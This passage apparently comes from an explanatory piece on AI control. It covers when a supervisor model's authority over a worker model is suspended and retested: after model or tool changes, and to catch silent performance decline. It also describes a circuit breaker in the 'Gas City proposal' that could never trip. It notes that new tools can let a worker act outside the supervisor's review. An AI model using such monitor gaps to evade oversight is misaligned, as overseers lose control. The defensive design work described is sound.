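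The power should be suspended when the worker or supervisor model changes, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old measurements describe a different pair of models. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when the models it watches become riskier. A new supervisor can record its decisions while the old one stays in charge. When the worker model is new, the supervisor should return to the milder actions until it passes the tests again. New tools also call for a retest, since they can let a worker act in ways the supervisor doesn't review.

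Performance can also decline without any obvious change. Sanden recommends scoring each model against a fixed set of cases every night and testing the safeguards. An organisation should simulate a burst of stops and a run of reversals in the supervisor's controls, and confirm that each one suspends the supervisor's power. The circuit breaker in the first version of the Gas City proposal could never trip, and a test like this would have exposed the fault.
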